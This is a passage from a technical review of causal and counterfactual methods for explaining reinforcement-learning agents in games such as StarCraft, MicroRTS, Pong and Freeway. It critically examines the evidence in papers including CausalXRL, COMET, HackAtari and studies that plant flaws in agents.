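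Something similar happened in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. From 150,000 recorded steps, the program found no causes for whether the craft comes to rest. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings offered too few opportunities to find any, but also conclude that coming to rest isn't an important consideration for the agent. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent could be trying to come to rest on every landing and the test would still miss it if the recordings contained too few examples.

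To measure accuracy, they built an artificial task with five variables, four actions and known equations. The method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Running the tests separately for each action gave 97.0%, and using the weights without testing for arrows gave 90.0%. Only 26 of the 100 possible combinations of arrow and action are real under the task's equations, so a graph with no arrows would get 74% if the score counts all 100 equally. 99.3% is still very good, but the task is much simpler than StarCraft.

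The comparison does show that the tests are useful. Without them, the model for Build-Marine gave the game time a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots. The resulting explanation would be that there are four depots because the time is 140, when in fact the agent builds more depots as the game goes on.

### Training an agent with the same model

An explanatory model that leaves out most arrows might predict badly. Yu and colleagues compared theirs with dense models, which predict each output from all the inputs, by training agents on play simulated by each model and comparing the rewards. They don't report the models' prediction errors side by side.

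In CartPole, Build-Marine and two versions of LunarLander, agents trained with the causal model did about as well as those trained with dense models. They learned faster than agents without a model in CartPole and one version of LunarLander, and reached higher rewards in Build-Marine. In the other version of LunarLander, all the methods earned similar rewards. So leaving out arrows hardly hurts performance, at least in tasks with a handful of variables.

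Yu and colleagues argue that using one model for both training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This is only partly convincing, because the agent is still a neural network that doesn't use the model when it acts. But the missing arrow from workers to money shows how the argument could hold. If the agent trains in play simulated without that arrow, extra workers never bring in money, so it has little reason to build them. The graph would then correctly explain why this agent neglects workers, even though it leaves out a real effect in StarCraft.

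Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that someone has to supply the variables. For Atari games, the variables could come from an object detector or from the game's memory, but the graph can't include an object, such as a bullet, that isn't among them.

### CausalXRL estimates effects instead

Zhang and colleagues wanted explanations for games where one player commands many units at once. In such games, a viewer learns little from an arrow for each action that they couldn't see by watching. Their main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid. The game state has 27 numbers for each square, or 6,912 in total. Experts replace these with a few features, such as the number of barracks or workers on each side. The paper's appendix describes how experts propose features separately, debate their disagreements while looking at replays, and then vote.

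CausalXRL uses the Rubin causal model, a framework best known from medicine and the social sciences. The effect of a treatment on a patient is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it. We only ever observe one of the two, so a statistical model has to predict the other. CausalXRL treats one feature as the treatment and another as the outcome, and holds the remaining features fixed:

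effect of j on i = f(feature j = 1, other features) − f(feature j = 0, other features)

Here f predicts how much feature i will change by the next recorded step. The features are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose f predicts 0.3 new archers (called Ranged units in MicroRTS) when the number of barracks is 1 on this scale, and 0.1 when it is 0. The estimated effect of barracks on archers is then 0.2.

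The function f is a Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) model, which adds up the predictions of many small trees. BART produces a range of plausible effects instead of a single number. CausalXRL draws an arrow if the middle 95% of this range lies entirely above or below zero.

Zhang and colleagues explain in their slides that the program goes through every pair of features this way and holds the game step fixed. Holding the step fixed is a sensible precaution against the problem Yu and colleagues had with time and supply depots.

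### A graph of the whole strategy and a graph of one moment

The global graph combines all the recorded games and shows which features affect which. A local graph comes from applying the same BART models to a single state, and it also shows the size and sign of each effect.

In one state, the blue agent was building barracks while its red opponent produced a Heavy, a strong fighting unit. The local graph had an arrow from blue barracks to blue archers and a negative one from blue archers to red Heavies. A few steps later, an archer from the new barracks destroyed a red Heavy. The researchers also simulated building more blue Heavies, which according to the graph would reduce the number of red ones, and a blue Heavy destroyed a red one. Both outcomes fit the graph, but each is a single example, and fighting units can be expected to destroy enemies anyway.

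A sensitivity analysis in the appendix is more informative. Raising the range from 90% to the standard 95% removed five arrows from a global graph, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavies. Both links are real, since only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavies in the game. One possible reason is that the number of bases varies too little to learn much from. Raising the range to 99% removed the arrows between blue Heavies and blue archers, which the paper had interpreted as a trade-off in the agent's production. So the standard graph omits some rules of the game and includes some arrows with fairly weak support.

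The arrows also reflect the combined effects of the rules of MicroRTS, the agent's policy, and the policy of its opponent, a program that won a MicroRTS competition in 2020. A different opponent could change the graph even if the agent stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates that should match the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, and say the graphs aren't meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning. The lay summary of *CausalXRL* is less carefully worded and promises "the reasons behind specific decisions".

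### Predicting actions, and doing it quickly

To test whether the graphs match behaviour, Zhang and colleagues recorded trained agents for 200 episodes and included the actions among the features. They predicted each action from the features with arrows pointing to it, using BART models weighted by the strength of the arrows. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of a linear model and a decision tree. PongDuel is a two-player version of Pong. The last three columns give the time to construct the global graph. PC and FCI are standard methods based on independence tests.

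| Task | Features | Linear model (%) | Decision tree (%) | CausalXRL (%) | PC (s) | FCI (s) | CausalXRL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

CausalXRL does best in every task except CartPole, but the test set includes only cases where the graph contains a cause of the action. These may be the cases where the action is easiest to predict, and the paper doesn't report how many cases were excluded.

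The comparison also can't separate the effect of the graph from that of the predictor, because BART combines many trees and will often beat a single tree on the same data. A fairer baseline would be BART with all the features and no graph. If that did equally well, the graph would not be improving accuracy.

CausalXRL is much faster than PC in relative terms. For n features, it examines about n² pairs, while PC may need around n^(k+2) steps in the worst case, where k is the largest number of neighbours of any feature. With 14 features and k = 3, that is 196 pairs against more than 500,000 steps.

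However, the causal world model also needs just one test per pair. Yu and colleagues say its running time grows with n³, but they include the time for each test, which grows with the number of variables. CausalXRL's n² counts only the pairs. Zhang and colleagues didn't time the two systems against each other. Half a second for 182 ordered pairs is less than 3 milliseconds per pair, so fast for BART that the measurement may not include fitting the models.

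### Eight experts

Zhang and colleagues asked eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games multiple-choice questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS. With the local graph, the participants gave eight correct answers out of eight. Without the graph, but with access to earlier states and Shapley values for the features, they gave four out of eight.

The totals suggest that everyone answered one question in each condition. If so, all four errors would fall in the same condition by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and draw no statistical conclusions from it. The questions also suited the graph. One asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more Heavies, and a graph with arrows leading out of "red Heavy" nearly shows the answer.

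The experts rated the local graphs between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5 on every question about explanation and trust. They rated the global graph 3.75 on whether it contained enough information, and one expert wanted it to show whether each effect was positive or negative. The same expert at first thought the two negative arrows between Heavies and archers contradicted each other, and understood them as a trade-off only after the experimenter helped.

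### Causes that aren't on the list

Both systems assume that their list of variables includes everything that could affect two of those variables at once. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that they include all relevant state variables, but their MicroRTS features include unit counts and not unit positions.

Suppose red attacks the blue base in half of the recorded steps. During an attack, the agent has an extra archer 80% of the time, and red loses 0.5 Heavies per step to other blue units. At other times, the agent has an extra archer 20% of the time and red loses nothing. In steps with an extra archer, red loses 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 Heavies on average, compared with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in steps without one. The estimated effect of the archer is therefore −0.3 Heavies per step, although archers never hit anything in this example. Adding a feature for "red is attacking the base" would fix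 the error, but someone has to identify that feature first.

Recorded play is also less informative than its size suggests, because neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical. A recording of 150,000 frames contains much less evidence than 150,000 separate experiments. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists causal discovery from sequential data as an open problem, because most methods assume that the data points are independent.

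### Recordings of an agent with fixed habits

The independence test can detect whether flapping affects the bird's height only if the data include frames that are the same except for the flap. An agent that follows a fixed rule never produces such frames, because it always does the same thing in the same situation. The action then adds no information to the other inputs, so the test yields no arrow from the flap to anything.

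Yu and colleagues assume in their proof that this case does not occur. In practice, they avoided it by adding noise to the LunarLander agent's actions and by recording the Build-Marine agent throughout its training. But even recordings of training can leave out an important part of the game, as happened with the workers.

A good policy can also hide causes in a less obvious way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a maze. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals will earn a reward. A trained agent takes a different path for each color, so its location soon reveals the signal. In recordings of its play, anyone who knows the location can predict the reward without the signal. A test like the one in the causal world model would therefore find no arrow from the signal to the reward, even though the signal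 determines which goal earns the reward.

The agents can be misled by the same correlation. When Suau and colleagues added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, agents trained with PPO often went to the wrong goal because they had learned to rely on their location and ignore the signal. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, points out that other research on misleading correlations mostly studies ones the agent didn't help create.

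More varied data helps. A DQN agent that learned from its last 100,000 steps coped with the ice, while one that learned from only the last 10,000 got worse. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones protected PPO agents in the maze, but random actions weren't enough in a task where the agent had to fetch a key. These results suggest that recordings from many stages of training, with plenty of random actions, are much better for learning a causal graph than recordings of the finished agent alone.

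### Effects within a single step

In Flappy Bird, a flap changes the bird's speed, which changes its height within the same frame. The causal world model doesn't allow arrows between two outputs, so it would draw separate arrows from the flap to the next speed and the next height. The predictions would still be right, but the graph wouldn't show that the flap affects height through speed.

If chance affects both outputs, predicting them separately also makes the predictions worse. A gust of wind that lifts the bird might change its speed and height together. A model that predicts them separately could combine a speed that includes the gust with a height that doesn't, a combination that never occurs in the game. The problem grows with the length of a step. In the Build-Marine chain, the agent gains four depots in a single step, so a lot of cause and effect happens between observations.

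CausalXRL has the same weakness because it predicts the change in each feature from the features one recorded step earlier. If a worker dies and the enemy takes its place within that step, the graph can't show which came first.

### Changing the actions at random

Random changes to the agent's actions avoid some of these problems. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random amount to every action while the agent plays. These amounts are independent of the state and of any hidden cause, so if reward tends to rise when they shift an action in one direction, the shift caused the increase. The method then searches for a single summary of the states and actions that best accounts for the differences in total reward.

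One of their agents had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The method showed that pushing the pendulum in the negative direction near the end of an episode would increase the reward. The researchers checked and found that the agent often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and swung it all the way round again. The method also showed that swinging the arm forward too early led to low rewards for a robot playing table tennis.

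Kekić and colleagues change only the actions, so their experiments don't directly test what the agent would do if a ball or a bullet were somewhere else. They also tested only continuous actions, such as the force on a pendulum. For discrete actions, such as firing or moving, they suggest disturbing the policy's settings. The sticky actions in Atari games might also work, since they change the agent's actions at random.

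### An 82% improvement over random numbers

The survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues includes its own experiment on causal explanations. They trained a neural network to predict the next state in CartPole and LunarLander from the current state and action. They then measured each feature's importance by how much the predicted next state changes when that feature changes slightly.

They measured stability by how much the importance scores varied between similar states. The variance averaged 0.013 for the causal explanations and 0.075 for random ones. They describe this as an 82% reduction, the average of 96% for CartPole and 68% for LunarLander, and conclude that causal explanations are more trustworthy than correlational ones.

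The experiment didn't include any correlational explanations. Its baseline was random scores, which would not be expected to be similar in similar states. Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, so the baseline's 0.075 is roughly what a random number generator would produce. The paper also describes the baseline as giving every feature the same importance, but then the variance would be zero, giving the baseline the best result.

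It is easy to produce stable importance scores that explain nothing. A program that always ranked the pole's angle as the most important feature in CartPole would be perfectly stable, whatever the agent did. In the Flappy Bird equations, raising the bird by 1 always raises its next height by 1, so this importance score would never vary either. The low variance in CartPole may also reflect simple physics.

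Like the equations in an action influence model, the importance scores describe the game rather than the policy, so they can't be used to tell two agents apart. A useful comparison would include saliency maps or Shapley values for the agent's own choices and check whether the scores change when the agent's behaviour does.

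## Recovering the game's own rules: COMET and game description languages

INSIGHT's formula for Pong relied mostly on the two paddles and hardly used the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) had already explained why an agent can play well this way. Pong's program moves the opponent's paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height almost matches the ball's, with a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore return the ball by watching the opponent's paddle.

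SCoBots are agents that receive a list of objects along with relations such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to play from this list, and a decision tree then copies the network. Reading the tree for Pong showed that it chose moves by the vertical distance between the paddles and made little use of the ball. One possible reason is that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

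To test this, they made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and agents trained on pixels dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps for the pixel agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have thought the agents were following the ball. SCoBots whose object list left out the opponent played well both in the original game and with the paddle hidden, so the hidden version isn't too hard to play.

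Listing the objects doesn't prevent the shortcut. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* compares PPO agents that receive different inputs. Pong scores range from −21 to 21. The middle column gives scores for a version of the game in which the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent.

| Input | Original game | Opponent stops | Opponent hidden |
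|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pixels | 21.0 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Pixels of the objects only | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| White boxes for objects | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes shaded by object type | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate layer for each type | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the list did worst, losing every point when the opponent stopped. The study suggests that image-processing networks favour things that are close together, so they link the agent's paddle to the ball that bounces off it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with grey pixels uses the same kind of network and still lost. It is also strange that removing the background helped so much, since Pong's background is nearly plain.

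### Easier games, lower scores

The version in which the opponent stops comes from HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 altered Atari games. Most of the alterations make a game easier or should make no difference to a person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports how agents trained on the original games scored in the altered ones. The table shows three games. C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method with a larger network.

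| Game | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | MDQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 5 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Opponent stops | −15 | −13 | −18 | −16 | −15 | 6 |
| Freeway | 27 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 31 | 33 |
| All cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 35 |
| All cars stopped at the edge | 6 | 34 | 0 | 40 | 39 | 11 |
| Space Invaders | 4173 | – | 3225 | 6183 | 1406 | 11514 |
| Shields moved 1 pixel | 1314 | – | 3853 | 2863 | 1533 | 10415 |
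| Shields moved 3 pixels | 475 | – | 1037 | 820 | 1158 | 8252 |

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road with ten lanes of cars. With the cars stopped, the agent only has to keep walking, but four of the six agents almost never got across. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels cut DQN's score by nearly 90%, while PPO's drop was small enough to be due to chance.

The study measures the change in score after subtracting what a random player gets:

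change = [(altered score − random score in altered game) − (original score − random score in original game)] / |original score − random score in original game|

Suppose random play scores −20 in both versions of Pong. An agent whose score falls from 18 to −15 goes from 38 points above random to 5, a change of (5 − 38)/38, or −87%. This correction doesn't account for the points that remain available in the modified game. In Kangaroo, the agent can earn points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys also removes a source of reward. But the player can still collect fruit and climb to the baby kangaroo, yet the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0.

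About 130 people also played 15 of the games, each in the original and one altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pacman. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they could learn during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. People also always played the altered version last, after more practice. Still, stopped cars seem very unlikely to make Freeway harder.

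A fall in score shows that the agent depended on something that changed, but not which thing. Moving the shields might lower the score of an agent that uses them to judge its own position, or of one that has memorised its moves, as the Amidar agent had. Knowing exactly how the game works helps researchers choose a more informative test.

### Finding objects in 128 bytes

An Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The position of every moving object has to come from these numbers, so OCAtari, the package that lists a game's objects, uses them instead of analysing the picture.

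To find the right bytes, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random players and DQN agents play each game while a colour filter tracked the objects on the screen. They then checked which bytes correlated with each object's properties. They could also change one byte at a time and see what moved. Some games needed more work, such as Kangaroo, where the player's position is spread over several bytes, one of which gives the height as a category.

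Reading objects from memory is about 50 times faster than filtering colours. On seven games, it reached an average F1 score of 94, compared with 77 and 32 for two methods that learn to find objects in pictures. These scores were calculated against OCAtari's own colour filter, so the 94 measures agreement between two hand-built methods rather than accuracy against the game's code.

OCAtari gives the positions of objects but not the rules for how they move. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET (Causal Object-centric Model Extraction Tool), a system meant to recover those rules. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (June 2026) describes an unrelated planning algorithm that is also called COMET.

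### COMET, one byte at a time

COMET starts from a recording of play that includes the picture, the action and all 128 bytes of the Atari's RAM at every step. The researchers used one human-played episode of about 8,000 steps for each of their two games, Pong and Freeway. OCAtari lists the objects in every frame.

COMET then looks for a formula that computes each property from the bytes. It uses symbolic regression, which tries many formulas and favours short ones that fit the data. For the vertical position of the ball in Pong, counted downwards from the top of the screen, it found

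ball's position = ram[54] − 14

where ram[54] is the number stored in byte 54. Some formulas include the edges of the playing field. The height of the agent's paddle is the smaller of 15 and 207 − ram[51], and its top edge is normally at ram[51] − 13. Adding 207 − ram[51] to that position gives 194, so the paddle's lower edge can't go below 194. The formula describes a paddle that slides partly out of view at the bottom.

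Next, COMET looks for the rule that changes each byte from one step to the next, and for the condition under which the rule applies. For the ball, the rule is

next ram[54] = ram[54] + ram[56]

If ram[54] is 100 and ram[56] is 2, the ball is at 86 now and at 88 in the next step. Since the rule uses byte 56, COMET adds that byte to its list and looks for a rule for it too. It continues until the list is empty, which must happen because there are only 128 bytes.

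The conditions matter in Freeway, where cars have different speeds. Cars 5 and 6 move at every step. Cars 8 and 9 move only when a counter in another byte reaches 0, which happens every three or four frames. COMET found these counters. An arrow in a causal graph wouldn't be enough to reproduce this behaviour, because it shows that the counter affects the car but not when the car moves.

Finally, a language model, GPT-4o, receives the equations and suggests what each byte means. The program adds one byte to the ball's vertical position, and GPT-4o correctly identified that byte as the ball's vertical speed. Naming the byte is much easier than naming IMONet's latents, because the equation links the byte to an object with a known name.

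### How accurate the equations are

Dillies and colleagues compared the bytes linked directly to objects with an existing list of what Atari's bytes mean, and all of them matched. They tested the other bytes by changing the memory and watching the game. For instance, when they set the ball's horizontal speed to 0, the ball moved straight up or down. They don't report a percentage for accuracy.

These changes also revealed an error in COMET's rules for Freeway. The rules for the cars include ram[22], which is always −1 during play. Changing this byte doesn't affect the cars, so COMET wrongly included a constant as a cause. The signs also look wrong, because with ram[22] at −1 the published equation makes car 5's position decrease, but according to the text it increases.

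The error in Pong is more interesting. COMET's rule for the opponent's paddle is

next ram[21] = ram[21] + ram[56]

where ram[21] gives the paddle's position and ram[56] is the ball's vertical speed. According to this rule, the paddle copies the ball's movement. In the real game, it moves towards the ball's position. The two rules disagree if, for example, the ball is below the paddle but moving up. This rarely happens in normal play, because the paddle stays close to the ball, so the search settled on the simpler formula. COMET had been misled by the same correlation as the agents it was supposed to help.

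An intervention would expose the mistake. If we stop the ball's vertical movement while the ball is below the opponent's paddle, COMET's rule predicts that the paddle will stop too, but the real paddle keeps moving down. Dillies and colleagues plan to build such interventions into COMET, but so far they have only used them to check results by hand.

The published graphs also lack some of the most important rules. The graph for Pong doesn't show how the ball bounces off a paddle or how a player scores a point. In the graph for Freeway, the chicken's position depends only on the joystick, but in the game a collision with a car also knocks the chicken back. Someone who knew only these equations wouldn't understand why the agent avoids cars.

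The abstract calls the models exact and says they reduce the danger of shortcuts. The poster by Dillies and colleagues makes a stronger claim, that agents with causal world models act for the right reasons. The paper doesn't train an agent with such a model, so it provides no direct evidence for this claim. It does show that symbolic regression on one recording can recover many of the rules for how objects move.

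### Rewriting the games

Researchers can also obtain editable rules by programming the game again. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) did this by hand for more than 45 Atari games in *JAXtari*. They used language models to compare the new code with the original manuals and documentation, and people then played both versions side by side.

With the source code, a researcher can change parts of a game that they can't change by editing memory. For example, the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo aren't stored in the console's working memory, but a researcher can move them in JAXtari. They can also turn a bonus into a penalty or punish the agent for punching.

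The rewritten games differ from the originals in small details, and the researchers warn that an agent trained on one version may fail on the other for that reason alone. JAXtari is therefore of little use for explaining agents already trained on the originals, and is better suited to training and testing new ones. Training an agent from pixels for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so a researcher can test a suspected shortcut in many agents within a day. The new agents learned some of the same shortcuts, such as those in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

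### Inferring rules from ten frames

COMET needs access to the console's memory, whereas *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn, 2026) examines whether language models can infer a game's rules from play alone. It uses games written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), where a short text file lists the types of objects, what happens when two objects meet, and how the game ends. The inferred rules can therefore be compared with the actual ones.

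They chose nine games from 80 to be as different from each other as possible. Each recording had ten frames, each written as a grid of words such as "wall" and "box". In the first task, the models only had to pick the right game from a list of descriptions. The two best models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-8B, were right about 77% and 75% of the time. Qwen3-8B was about 80% accurate with an expert's descriptions but about 45% accurate when it had to write the descriptions itself from the games' names, so it hadn't simply memorised these games.

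In the main task, the models wrote the rules themselves, either directly as a VGDL file or by first writing a causal model of the game and then translating it into VGDL. Four language models compared the two resulting files with the real one and chose the better, without knowing which method had produced which. The table shows how often they preferred the file based on a causal model. For Qwen3-8B, it also shows how similar each file was to the real one, where 1 means identical by the measure used.

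| Information in addition to the frames | Direct, similarity | Causal model first, similarity | Causal model preferred, Qwen3-8B (%) | Causal model preferred, QwQ-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 0.653 | 91.7 | 58.8 |
| VGDL grammar and an example | 0.670 | 0.710 | 84.4 | 52.9 |
| Grammar and the game's description | 0.692 | 0.716 | 59.4 | 82.4 |
| Grammar and several games' descriptions | 0.694 | 0.693 | 75.0 | 67.6 |
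| The real file without its rules | 0.955 | 0.939 | 37.5 | 51.5 |

Writing a causal model first seems to help, especially when the smaller model has little other information. Across all levels, each judge preferred this method for both models, in 52% to 81% of cases. Qwen3-8B gave the highest figures as a judge, including 81% on its own output, so the 52% to 67% range from the three outside judges is probably a better guide.

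These numbers don't show whether the rules are right. A judge can prefer the better of two wrong files. Similarity between texts is also a poor measure of whether two games work the same way. In VGDL, "avatar enemy > killSprite" means that the player dies when the two meet. Swapping the first two words barely changes the text, but it makes a very different game in which the enemy dies instead.

Jiwatode and colleagues acknowledge that they need better measures of causal accuracy. A natural test would be to run the same actions in the real game and the inferred one and compare the results. Ten frames may also omit the event a rule describes. If the player never meets an enemy, the recording can't show who dies, and the model can only infer it from the word "enemy".

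### Translating the rule file

If the rule file is available, guessing is unnecessary. The same three researchers, Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn, made this point in September 2026 in *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models*, which describes how to translate a VGDL file directly into a structural causal model, with a new set of variables for every tick of the game's clock.

Their example is a small game in which the player must reach a goal and avoid an enemy that moves at random. The model has three kinds of outside variables: the player's actions, the random numbers and the initial layout. Each object has variables for its position and for whether it is still alive. The translation of the rule that enemies kill the player is

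player alive next = kill(player alive now, player and enemy overlap now, enemy alive now)

Another equation counts the living players, and the player loses when the count reaches 0. These equations form a chain from a move to a collision to losing the game, the kind of chain Madumal and colleagues drew by hand.

Including the random numbers makes counterfactuals possible. For example, suppose a player walked right and died. To find out whether waiting would have saved them, we keep the enemy's random numbers from that game, change the action to "wait" and recompute what happens.

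Jiwatode and colleagues write that the method guarantees fidelity to the game's rules, but the published equations leave some details open. The equations check for a collision using the positions before the move, so the player would die one tick after running into the enemy. The player's next position has two equations, one for walking and one for bouncing off walls, while a structural causal model needs one equation per variable. A program could combine the two, but it would have to apply them in the same order as the game engine. The paper includes no experiments comparing the translated model with a running game.

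The paper also notes that the model grows with the rule file and that complicated physics may require approximations. If the game's code contains a bug that isn't in the rule file, the causal model will be wrong about the game people play.

### A console with gradients

*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (June 2026) offers exact knowledge at a lower level, that of the Atari console's hardware. It describes two new versions of this hardware that run the original game programs. In tests on 64 games, both matched an established emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel.

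The purpose is to test explanation methods on a complex system that people fully understand. The paper takes the idea from Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. Even with perfect data, the methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the chip was organised.

Many explanation methods need gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. A console works with whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, so most of its gradients are zero or undefined. The new versions replace them with approximations while keeping the console's results exact. For a decision with exact value h and smooth approximation s, the program computes

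s + constant(h − s)

If h is 1 and s is 0.8, the result is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, as on the real console. When the program computes the gradient, it treats the 0.2 as a constant, so only the smooth part, s, contributes.

The paper demonstrates this in Space Invaders by testing how the joystick affects the picture. An ordinary gradient is zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole number, so an explanation based on it would wrongly imply that the joystick does nothing. With a smoother way of drawing the cannon, all of the gradient for "right" falls on the cannon. In the reverse direction, the effect on the cannon's rightward movement is +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down".

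Because the wiring is known, anyone can verify that these results are correct. But they come from one demonstration in one game, and the paper hasn't yet compared explanation methods. It also states that its gradients explain the machine rather than a policy. A saliency method that works on the console could still fail on a neural network, since the two compute very differently. A failure on the console would be more informative, because it would give a clear reason to doubt the method.

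### Which correlations to break

Even a perfect model of Pong would not show whether an agent watches the ball or the opponent's paddle, just as we couldn't distinguish agents A and B using the equations for Flappy Bird. The table of altered games shows how much agents can differ under the same rules. C51, i-DQN and MDQN all scored between 32 and 34 in normal Freeway. When the cars stopped at the edge, C51 scored 34 and MDQN scored 40, but i-DQN scored 0.

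An exact model is useful because it shows which features are correlated and how to separate them. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, but it has no effect on where the ball will arrive while the ball is travelling towards the agent. An investigator can therefore freeze that paddle during this time without making the agent's task harder. If the agent then misses, it probably relied on the paddle.

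COMET's equations for Freeway suggest a test that would be harder to think of by watching:

- next ram[113] = ram[113] + ram[22], for car 5
- next ram[112] = ram[112] − ram[22], for car 6

Cars 5 and 6 move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the sum of their positions stays the same except when a car leaves the screen. An agent could time its crossing of car 6's lane by watching car 5, and we wouldn't notice in the original game. Changing byte 113 moves car 5 but not car 6. If the agent then walks into car 6, we have found a shortcut. COMET's mistake about ram[22] doesn't affect this test, because the two cars' movements are equal and opposite either way.

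The rules can also help identify a bad test. In another altered version of Freeway, one random car stops, and all six agents' scores fell to between 16 and 24. A car that stops in the chicken's path blocks even a perfect agent, because according to COMET's model the chicken's horizontal position is always 44, so it can't walk around the car. The lower scores therefore don't by themselves show that the agents rely on another shortcut.

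Scores are a fairly indirect measure. A more direct test would change only the opponent's position in the frames the agent receives and check whether the agent chooses a different action, then do the same with the ball. Like Sieusahai and Guzdial's sprite swaps, this test needs a control, such as edits that shouldn't affect the agent's choice.

These methods require access that is unusual outside games. COMET reads the console's memory, and the VGDL translation needs the rule file. Dillies and colleagues defend their use of memory on the grounds that most agents, even in industry, train at least partly in simulators, whose internal state is available to whoever runs them. That is a reasonable defence for finding shortcuts an agent learned in the simulator. It doesn't help with traffic on a real road, where nobody has the equations and separating two features may require physically setting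 up a situation that rarely occurs.

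## Can people use the explanations? Studies with planted flaws and unexpected actions

Someone who knows the rules of Pong can design a test to check whether an agent watches the wrong paddle. Most people who have to rely on an agent won't run such tests and will judge it from videos or explanations. Whether an explanation helps them is easiest to measure when the researchers already know the right answer, for example because they planted a flaw in the agent.

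In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another that couldn't see its own ship (the cannon). They then asked people which agent had the fault and what it couldn't see.

### Generating the smallest change to a frame

Their explanations are pictures. A program takes a frame from the game and draws a slightly different one in which the agent should act differently. In one example, the agent moves left and shoots, but with one alien missing it would move right. This is a counterfactual about the policy, like the one in which lowering the gap by 2 stops agent B from flapping.

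The agent is an A3C network. Most of its layers turn the last four frames into 256 internal numbers, and a final layer turns these into action probabilities. To draw the new frame, the program first needs new probabilities that favour the desired action a′. Setting the probability of a′ to 1 could produce unrealistic pictures, because the agent may never be that certain. Instead, a separate network compresses the 256 numbers to a list w of 128, arranged so that small changes lead to internal states the agent might really have. Starting from the current list w₀, the program looks for the w that minimises

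‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | w))

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. Raising the probability of a′ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the second term by about 2.2, so the change is worthwhile if the squared distance stays below that.

An encoder then summarises the original frame in 16 numbers, and a generator redraws the frame from these numbers and the action probabilities. Without a further constraint, the generator would not use the probabilities, because the 16 numbers already describe the frame. To prevent this, another network learns to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. The 16 numbers then contain mostly information unrelated to the agent's choice, so the generator has to use the probabilities to redraw the rest of the frame. Feeding in the new probabilities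 therefore changes the parts of the picture related to the agent's choice.

The change is therefore small when measured in the agent's internal numbers, but it may still alter many objects or pixels. The generator also learns from recorded play, so it has the same weakness as a mimic tree. If aliens and bullets usually appear together, it may remove both even when only the bullet matters. Its training doesn't include a check that the agent chooses a′ in the new frame.

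Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate how real frames looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The gap between real and generated frames was almost a full point, but they did not find it significant. Shots sometimes vanish from the generated frames, and one frame from Seaquest contains two submarines.

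### The agent that couldn't see its own ship

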